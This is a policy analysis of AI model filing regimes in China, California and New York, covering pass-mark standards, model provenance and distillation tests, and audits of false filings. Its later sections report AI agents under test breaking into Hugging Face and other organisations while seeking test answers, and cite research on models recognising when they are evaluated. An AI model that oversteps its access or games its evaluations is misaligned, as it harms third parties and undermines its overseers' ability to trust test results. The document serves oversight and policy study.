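The oldest layer of China's filing system is the algorithm registry. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, dates the registry to March 2022, when it covered the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, video apps and search results. In January 2023 it expanded to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or video. The duty to file applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most popular apps. Under the 2022 rules, a company files within ten working days after its service starts, so the registry is not a gate on release.

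The 2023 Interim Measures use almost the same words for generative AI, but officials built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the old one. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls this a dual system. It draws on official documents and interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it between April and June 2024. The lawyers considered the algorithm registry largely a formality, while for the newer filing officials repeatedly tested the model. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

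The third layer is registration (*dengji*) with a local office of the CAC, for applications that call a model already on file, such as a shopping app whose assistant runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials mainly look at the application because the underlying model has already gone through filing.

### How a service gets its number

To offer Heron to the Chinese public, Northfield, the imaginary developer, would need a subsidiary in mainland China to file on its behalf. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, says that offering a foreign model directly from abroad is hardly realistic. The CAC can tell other bodies to block a foreign service that breaks the Chinese rules.

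The subsidiary would typically enter Heron in the algorithm registry, then prepare the larger file. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a safety self-assessment, the service agreement for users, the rules staff follow when labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. The subsidiary would also create test accounts so that provincial officials could use Heron.

The lawyers gave conflicting accounts of what happens next. Some said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only forward the documents to the CAC in Beijing. Some had heard that the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing. But the lawyers agreed that if officials dislike Heron's answers, Northfield adjusts the model and resubmits it until the officials are satisfied. Heron then receives a filing number and appears on a public list.

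According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), an application must show users the name and number of the model it runs on. Anyone can therefore check whether a product is on the list, but the number does not show what officials tested.

### The pass marks

Since November 2025, a national standard has covered the tests that companies run on their own models. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

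| What the company prepares | Minimum size | How it checks | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 | Updates them weekly | None |
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | Samples 1,000 by hand and 1,000 with software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Samples 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Samples 300 | At most 5% refused |
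| Training data | All of it | Samples 4,000 items of each type by hand and 10% with software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% with software |

For the last test of the model's answers, the standard requires questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs" that the model has to answer. A model that refuses more than one in 20 fails. This prevents a developer from making a chatbot politically safe by having it refuse every question about China.

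The drafters based the standard on a technical document from February 2024, keeping its main pass marks and adding more instructions on good practice. CSET, which translated the standard, cites the example of procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data unless the developer has permission. It also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

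GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction says it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. Companies also know the pass marks well, because Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft them, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Companies write their own test questions, so they may be tempted to choose easy ones. Requiring them to attach the questions to the filing helps somewhat, because officials can see what a company avoided asking. The test accounts help more, because officials can use them to put their own questions to the model.

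### Would Heron pass?

The standard's 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An examiner could reasonably put Heron's virus instructions under terrorism, national security or danger to other people's health, but the arithmetic would still be in Northfield's favour.

Suppose Northfield writes the minimum of 2,000 questions, and 50 of them cover terrorism, all about viruses. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those 50. At its usual rate of 31 in 40, Heron would give usable instructions for about 19 of them. If its other answers were harmless, 98% of its answers would pass, well above the required 90%.

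The refusal test is stricter, but Heron would probably pass it too. If 20 of the 500 questions that it should refuse were about viruses, a sample of 300 would include about 12. Heron would wrongly answer about nine of them and refuse the rest of the sample, for a refusal rate of 97%.

An average pass rate makes sense for insults or false rumours, where one bad answer in ten does limited damage and a company can correct it later, but it is poorly suited to weapons, because a person needs to learn how to build one only once. A standard for such risks would need a separate limit on bad answers for each risk, probably a much lower one.

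The standard's security rules mostly protect the model itself. Developers have to check their code for weaknesses, look for hidden backdoors and watch for malicious inputs. Heron could pass all of these checks and still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network.

Chinese policy documents have begun to cover the larger dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control, but it is guidance and sets no standard that a filing must meet. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes an August 2025 draft from the industry ministry and other agencies that would send some research on highly autonomous decision systems to outside experts for ethical review. This review would happen much earlier in a project than filing does, but the reviewers would not necessarily test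 for dangerous capabilities.

Officials using a test account can go beyond the written standard. An official who happened to ask Heron about viruses and found a problem could keep it offline until Northfield fixed the problem. The CAC does not publish what its examiners test, so it is unknown whether any of them ask such questions. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected content control to be central.

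### A licence or a routine?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree sharply about whether the filing amounts to an approval. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators began to treat it as a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices before launching a public service.

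Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for the period they cover. Officials had access to models before release and could block a launch. The default also resembles an approval system, because a service without a filing number stays offline if officials do nothing. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot formally fail. It keeps adjusting its model, and some companies may have to continue for a long time.

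The government lists only successful filings, so public data cannot show how many companies tried to file and did not succeed. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in May 2024, about 45% of which had completed the process. The developers of the rest had not necessarily tried, since 60 of the 305 models came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

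The growth in filings since then lends support to Zhang's reading. The CAC had listed 190 models by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that another 446 services completed the filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) suggests slower growth in January and February, but the next bulletin showed a rise. The total reached 988 by the end of June, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

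| Period | New services filed | New applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total by 31 October 2026, including earlier years | 1,245 | 955 |

Officials accepted more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Registrations of applications grew even faster, almost fivefold from the first two months of that period to the last two, though the New Year holiday probably held down the first figure. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) warns that the totals are not counts of models or companies. Nor are they counts of frontier models, because China's filing duty depends on a service's public influence, not on training compute.

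A rising number of acceptances is weak evidence that reviews have become more lenient. Companies may have learned what officials want, which a published standard makes easier, and the CAC may have hired more reviewers. However, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the full procedure for riskier models. In August that year, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs.

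China's system is closer to filing for some products and closer to approval for others. A company that adds a chat function to an already filed model now goes through a fairly predictable process at a local office. A company with a new public model still has to satisfy officials who can examine the model before release, although the interviews from 2024 are a poor guide to how many rounds of review that takes in 2026.

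### Apple's long wait

Apple's AI features for the iPhone show how the system can change a product. The CAC announced in July 2026 that it had registered Apple Intelligence for use on iPhones in China. A source told Reuters that the Chinese version would use models from Alibaba and Baidu (*Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China*, 2026). The CAC used the word "registered", but "cleared" in the Reuters headline fairly describes the practical effect.

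Li (2026), in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*, reports that this step followed a prolonged delay. The filing may not have caused all of the delay, since Apple also had to choose local partners. etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) says that Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026, and gives a filing number containing the digits 20250616. If those digits give the date the process began, 16 June 2025, it took almost 13 months, compared with the 30 working days in the 2022 rules. But the digits may mean something else, and one famous case is weak evidence about ordinary applicants.

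Apple's clearance was also specific to a type of device. The company completed a filing to add iPads and laptops, four months after the iPhone, according to a November headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Other foreign companies have launched products sooner by using Chinese models. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports that Mercedes-Benz and Volvo launched assistants on models from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and that BMW used another Chinese model. Siemens filed its own model in December 2025, and the law firm regards such filings as increasingly normal. But *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Trivium China's study of the registration data, found that foreign companies accounted for only 0.5% of the generative tools on record, compared with about 22% for organisations with ties to the state.

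The iPhone records also show how long a filing can last. The number that etnet found there for Alibaba's Qwen ends in 20230901 and apparently dates from 2023, and Alibaba has released several generations of Qwen since then. The national standard calls for developers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update and keep the records, which is less demanding than putting every new version through the official tests.

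### What happens to unfiled services

Chinese officials rely mostly on taking products offline. The Interim Measures let them order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Covington (2023), a law firm, reported that many generative AI apps, including many that ran on foreign services, had already disappeared from Chinese app stores over regulatory concerns.

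Enforcement has since become more systematic. Mondaq describes a national campaign in 2025 that first targeted unfiled models and then the misuse of AI, such as rumours and impersonation. In Shanghai, officials directed 15 large platforms to look for unfiled AI products and for advertisements and tutorials promoting them. By June, platforms in the city had removed or blocked more than 820,000 pieces of illegal content, closed or restricted over 1,400 accounts, and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline.

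A second campaign followed in 2026. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that had broken the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin. The figure covers several kinds of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing, and the Shanghai figures do not either. But Mondaq finds that content safety and failure to file or register have been the main reasons for administrative penalties across the country.

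Platforms make this enforcement easy. An app store or video site can look for a filing number much more easily than it can judge a model, and it has an incentive to do so because it needs to stay on good terms with the CAC. Phone approvals may also be starting to involve filing numbers. In October 2026, Chinese users noticed that the industry ministry's records for several iPhones listed the filing numbers of the phones' AI models. The records do not prove that a phone without these numbers would be rejected, but they give another authority a simple way to check whether its models have been filed.

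For a company that needs the public to use its product, removal from the app stores is far more serious than a daily fine like New York's.

### Models without a public service

The filing requirement applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. A tool for a company's own employees therefore normally needs no filing, although privacy and data security laws still apply.

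Sales to businesses are harder to classify. On one view, a service for a few named corporate customers, who use it only internally, is not public. On another, a standard product that any company can buy is public even if no consumer sees it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at how closed the group of users is and whether customers pass the AI functions on to outsiders.

A developer probably does not have to file anything just to publish a model's weights, the files that others need to run it. The Measures apply to services that provide generated content, and posting files for download is not such a service. Covington noted in 2023 that Chinese cloud companies were offering foreign open-source models to local developers, which suggests that officials did not treat supplying a model as a public AI service. A company that uses the weights to build a public chatbot in China has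 to file or register the chatbot, but people elsewhere can download the same model even if no Chinese official has tested it.

### What other countries could copy

Three features turned China's paper filing into a much stronger control, and legislators elsewhere could write all of them into a statute. Officials can use the product before release. A service cannot lawfully open to the public without a filing number. App stores and other businesses can check that number, so the regulator does not have to find every offender itself. A country that adopted all three would have an approval scheme and would have to defend it as one.

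The pass marks would transfer less well. They work for the CAC because it wants to control speech, and people can read 1,000 answers and decide which are unacceptable under Chinese rules. In the United States, a requirement that chatbots respect an official set of political values would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A limit on instructions for biological weapons would have a better chance of surviving in court, but no government has an agreed question bank to test for them.

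The CAC's freedom to demand another round is the hardest part to reproduce. American and European developers could challenge such demands in court. Chinese companies can also sue government agencies, but a company that never receives a formal refusal has no obvious decision to challenge. Companies will also need the same agency's goodwill for their next product, so most would presumably rather retrain the model than sue.

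This discretion also lets officials relax the gate without changing the law. In spring 2024 the CAC loosened its security assessments for data exports, partly because it could not keep up with the applications. It could also loosen its reviews of AI models if the government worried more about falling behind American developers. A general AI law could settle how much officials may demand and how quickly they must answer. China's main economic planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one.

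## Can a registry tell a new model from an old one, and a true file from a false one?

A registry can easily tell whether two model files are identical. If it has access to the models' weights, it can usually tell whether one model descends from the other. It is much worse at deciding which changes matter for safety. Checking whether a developer's filing is true is harder still, because an official has to run the model or hear from somebody inside the company.

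### When is a model "substantially modified"?

California requires a transparency report for every new frontier model and every "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) doesn't define that phrase. Large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to report, but smaller frontier developers don't have to. Anthropic used the same phrase when it argued that developers should update their system cards.

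Suppose Northfield, the imaginary developer of Heron, keeps training the model after release and two months later starts selling a new checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The new checkpoint has the same name and design as the old one, but it may be better at biology. If Northfield's framework is vague enough, the company could defensibly call the checkpoint either a routine update or a substantial modification.

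Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, raises the same question. California counts the computing power used for fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a fine-tuned Heron is still a frontier model, but that doesn't settle whether it needs a new report. California's vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the bill's final version also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The cluster of 50,000 chips that needs 23 days to reach the main threshold would reach this one in about a week. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that computing power, so the clause would have missed one of the changes that matter most.

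Northfield might also train a smaller model, Wren, on Heron's answers. This technique, called distillation, can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a lower cost. Wren has its own weights, so it is hard to call it a modified version of Heron, and if its training stays below 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier model under California's law either. That law has no clause covering distilled models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that New York's bill, as it stood that October, did cover models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

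Heron could also become more capable without any change to its weights. The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it published two scores for the same model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the model its task and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. An official who saw only the scores could easily have thought they came from two generations of model.

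A new harness probably wouldn't trigger a new report in California, because the law defines a frontier model by its training. Yet the legislature recognised that tools can make a model dangerous, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm that a model causes together with other software, if the model contributed materially.

Small changes also accumulate. If each of ten updates raised Heron's success rate on a hacking test by three percentage points, Northfield could plausibly call each one minor, although together they would raise it by 30 points. A registry can limit this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully tested, rather than with its immediate predecessor. Regulators of surgical mesh instead allowed long chains of comparison.

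McKernon and colleagues would let developers group related models into a family and keep full information only on the most capable member in each key measurable dimension. This would save a lot of paperwork. But a version of Heron with weaker safeguards might not be the most capable in any dimension the registry measures, so its details could go unrecorded.

### Tracing a model's origin

The simplest technical check is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single digit in a file produces a completely different one. Northfield could give the registry a hash of Heron's weights without handing over the weights. An inspector with access to the company's computers could later recalculate the hash and confirm that the model on sale was the one Northfield had registered.

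An inspector learns very little from a mismatch, because Northfield might have retrained the model for months or just saved it in another format. Somebody has to compare the models themselves to find out which happened.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared origins among 21 open-weight models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Some were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and others had separate origins. The tests found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. They still detected the link when a model had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. Under certain assumptions about training, the method also gives an exact probability that two unrelated models would look this similar by chance, which would help an official defend the finding in court.

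A developer could defeat these tests by shuffling a model's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that lines the units up before comparing them. It still separated related from unrelated models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch, but unlike the earlier tests, it doesn't give exact probabilities. None of these tests would connect Wren to Heron, because the researchers count a distilled model as independent.

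Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether one model was derived from another without using the weights. They sent random prompts to both models and counted how often the two produced the same next word or part of a word. Any two models will sometimes agree, so they also measured how often the suspected descendant agreed with other, unrelated models. They concluded that it was derived from the suspected parent only if it agreed with the parent significantly more often than with any of the others.

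They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. The test found 80% to 90% of the models derived from a suspected parent (its recall), and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were in fact derived from that parent (its precision). If a register contained 50 undeclared derivatives and these rates held, officials would find 40 to 45 of them and wrongly flag two to five other models. That is good enough to decide whom to question, but too weak to justify a fine by itself. The largest model in the study had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and nobody was trying to fool the test.

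*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to draw out a base model's preference between particular words, which models derived from it would inherit. It tests the method on five base models and about 700 suspect models, and reports better results than earlier query-based methods.

Distillation is the hardest relationship to detect. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspected student model with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, it measures how much more probable the teacher's answers are under the newer version. If the suspected student learned from a candidate, that candidate's answers should show the largest increase in probability. The method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly available models.

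Identifying a teacher known to be on the list is easier than deciding whether any teacher on the list was involved. In controlled experiments, a test for the second task was right in 82.9% of cases when the researchers had calibrated it on other students of the same teachers, and in 60.5% when the teacher was new to the test. Guessing would have scored 50%, since the true teacher was on the list in half of the cases. The test also named a wrong teacher in five of the 19 cases where the researchers had removed the right one from the list.

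The test needs the probabilities the student assigns to each word, which many companies don't disclose. It needs the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, they could no longer identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. Many commercial reasoning models show customers a summary of their reasoning or nothing at all. A law that covered distilled models, as New York's bill did in 2025, would therefore be hard to enforce from outside. An office that could demand both developers' records would have a much better chance of identifying the teacher, and might be able to do so from the training logs without any statistics.

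Access to weights makes most of this easier. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test for distillation that uses the student model's weights but not the teacher's. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from the internal pattern behind its refusals. It recommends the method for settings "where model submission is mandated", but does not test it against a developer who deliberately alters that pattern. The reliability of published methods is also disputed. *SELF* (2025) reports that one earlier method produces far too many false matches, and that someone could manipulate another to claim a model they had not built. *SELF* was promoting its own method, but a registry should still test any such tool independently before using it to accuse a company.

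| Change | What officials could establish | Is a new report due in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's later checkpoint | That the two are related, if they can compare the weights | If Northfield considers the change substantial |
| Fine-tuned Heron | That the two are related, usually even after heavy training | If Northfield considers the change substantial |
| Wren, trained on Heron's answers | A possible link, with many errors | Only if Wren is a frontier model itself |
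| Heron with new tools | That the weights are identical, from the hash | Probably not |

### New does not mean more dangerous

Even a perfect test of origin would show only a model's ancestry, not how dangerous it is. A model that Northfield trained from scratch could be less capable than Heron and harmless. Heron with better hacking tools could be much more dangerous than before, but a hash would still identify it as an old model. Patent searches had the same limitation.

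Novelty is still useful for sorting files. If 30 files arrive in a year and 20 describe models closely related to ones that specialists have already studied, the specialists can spend most of their time on the other ten. But if they skip the 20, developers will have a reason to describe every model as closely related to an old one.

A better trigger for a new filing would be a change that makes the previous safety results unreliable, including further training, new tools, weaker safeguards and publication of the weights. The EU's Code of Practice comes close with its rule on deliberate changes that undermine a safety case. The developer would still be the first to judge whether its old evidence held, but officials can dispute that judgment more easily than one about whether a change was "substantial".

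### Missing and incomplete files

When a law lets companies decide whether it applies to them, officials may be unable to tell a violation from a lawful omission. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers may decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered. An AI developer that files nothing after an update could similarly say that it had not substantially modified the model.

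Frontier developers have made such arguments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said it was not a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Earlier that month, TechCrunch had reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, calling it experimental, but had not yet published a safety report. Both releases came before California's law took effect. Under that law, a developer can no longer avoid a report by calling a frontier model experimental, but it can still dispute whether a model is a frontier model or a substantially modified one.

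When developers publish documents, they leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers made the test harder and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. That gap suggests that companies leave information out mostly by choice, although a company with a more valuable model has more to lose by describing it.

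The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well with false answers. There is little good evidence on how often developers' safety files are false, mainly because outsiders seldom have the records to compare them with. Origin tests can provide some evidence on one kind of claim, about where a model came from. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and says it trained its own from scratch. In a real case, Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derived from Llama 2. No comparable test exists for a claim that a model failed to give virus instructions, so somebody has to check that claim by asking the model for them.

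### How an honest file can mislead

A test result describes a model under particular conditions. If OpenAI had filed only Astra's 62.7%, the figure would have been true but would have badly understated what the model could do with better software around it. A registry should therefore ask for the harness, tools, number of attempts and state of the safeguards along with every score.

Northfield planned to delay Heron if more than two of 40 attempts (5%) produced usable virus instructions. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Northfield could therefore report its result accurately and still lead readers to greatly underestimate a persistent user's chance of getting usable instructions from Heron.

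The company may also have tested a different model from the one it released. Developers often test a checkpoint while training continues, because waiting for the final version would delay the launch. An honest file can therefore be wrong about the released model. Comparing hashes of the tested and released weights would at least show whether they differ.

Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one random example of each kind, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

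The study measured only whether models recognise tests, not whether they behave differently in them. Still, if a model refuses dangerous requests more often when they look like a test, even an honest developer will report results that make the model look safer than it is in use. Outside evaluators have the same problem unless their tests are more realistic. At best, a file can record whether the testers looked for signs of recognition, how often they found any, and whether the results changed when they made the test look like real use.

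California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the Legislature excluded deception in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is reasonable, because developers would otherwise have a reason to stop running these tests. However, officials may learn of the deception only if the developer chooses to mention it in a summary.

### How to catch a false file

Random audits would work well against crude lies. Suppose Northfield reported no successes in its 40 attempts, when the true number was 31. An auditor who picked three of the 40 questions at random and put them to Heron would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one usable answer, assuming Heron behaved as it had in Northfield's tests. The audit would take an afternoon. The auditor would need the questions, the released model with its safeguards in the same state as in those tests, and enough knowledge of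 biology to recognise a usable answer.

Audits can catch lies only in the files an office selects. If the office audited one file in five at random, a company that lied in one of its six reports that year would have a 20% chance of having that report audited, and a company that lied in all six would have a 74% chance of at least one audit. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, a 20% chance of discovery makes the expected fine for a single lie $200,000, far less than a large developer could earn from an earlier launch. To deter lying, the office would therefore need larger penalties or the power to suspend the model.

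Penalties for false statements do not by themselves help anyone detect them, and California's have gaps. The law forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to large developers. It also excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This rightly protects a company whose honest tests turn out to be wrong, but it also means that the Attorney General may have to show what the company's staff knew or should have known, and the published report is unlikely to contain that evidence.

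Outside evaluators can find what a developer missed as well as what it concealed, because they bring their own questions, but they can test only what they are given. An evaluator who gets Heron for a week without the model's usual tools may produce a careful report on a weaker product. California requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but the developer can lawfully report that it involved none. The Illinois audits will test only whether a company follows its own framework.

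Staff may be the only people who know that a bad result was left out of the file. A random audit of Northfield's questions would not reveal a second set that it had quietly dropped, but the person who ran that set could. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

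These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that the company had tested one checkpoint and released another might fall outside them, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of a suspected legal violation. The list of protected recipients also does not include journalists or outside researchers. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports the office has reviewed, which should give a first indication of whether employees use the channel.

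## Which dangers arise before release or outside the registry?

A gate at release can prevent only harm that comes after release. In 2026 several frontier models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still testing them. Some models may never appear in a registry, because their developers are too small or too far away, or because someone has stolen the models.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

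Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED, the company had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some safeguards reduced, and the models had gone looking for the test's answers.

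The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. The prototype was the main driver, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered four accounts on other companies' services.

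No filing rule in force at the time would have given officials a useful document about the prototype before the attack. OpenAI would never have had to give California a transparency report for a prototype it didn't release, and the prototype probably fell under the EU's exclusion for research models. New York will require large companies to file an ownership statement before developing a model there, but OpenAI could have filed a complete and accurate one and still run the same test. The closest requirement was for reports on training plans under President Biden's 2023 order, which was no longer in force.

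### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs led to break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mythos 5 had customers by June, but Anthropic does not say whether it was available at the time of its incident.

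In the most serious case, the model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, its code ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

A document filed before these tests would probably have assured officials, honestly but wrongly, that the models had no internet access. Anthropic believed the tests were isolated, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside testing partner, had left a connection open. An inspector who checked the connection could have discovered the error. A form that asked which company was responsible for checking the isolation might also have helped, because the two companies would have had to agree on an answer.

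### Reporting an incident afterwards

New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California does. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack arguably fit none of the four. They object that the law requires a report only if a model deceived someone, when officials may need the report to find out whether it did.

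California's emergency office took the same view of the result. Mission Local reports that its representative, Jonathan Snow, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures did not trigger the law either. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. According to a post by Goryachev, the company wants monitoring to cover training and evaluation as well as deployment.

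A lower reporting threshold could have given officials some warning. In May an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. If the law had required such events to be reported within 72 hours, officials would have received a second notice by 30 June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places many of the key events between 7 and 13 July, so officials would have had about a week to respond.

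It is less clear that they would have used it. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the June alert and decided the test could continue. An official with a short written notice would have known less than the staff did, and California's reporting law gave the emergency office no power to stop the test.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits. An auditor might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its tests, but an audit completed in April would have come before the warning signs in May.

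### New York's quarterly summaries

New York's law covers some risks that arise before release. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the office agrees to another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, but the office may share them with other government bodies. California's SB 53 already imposes a similar duty.

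New York's guidance gives companies 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit a summary, according to the National Law Review. The summary for April to June 2026 would have been due by 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The previous one would have been due by 30 April, before OpenAI's team saw the warning signs. Anthropic could have submitted its April to June summary on the same day it told the public.

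Scope is a problem as well as speed. The duty covers an assessment of catastrophic risk, which in New York means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that sees an agent use the internet without permission may not think the event belongs in such an assessment. The Act also does not define internal use, so a developer could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

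A company that makes no assessment may have nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty to report on assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones, unless the law sets a minimum. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to cover internal risks in the safety frameworks they write for themselves.

The summaries should be more useful for risks that build up slowly. If Northfield spent six months using Heron to write its own security software before selling the model, it would have to submit two summaries in that time. The office could learn from them what Heron was doing and ask about it.

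### The AI Kill Switch Act

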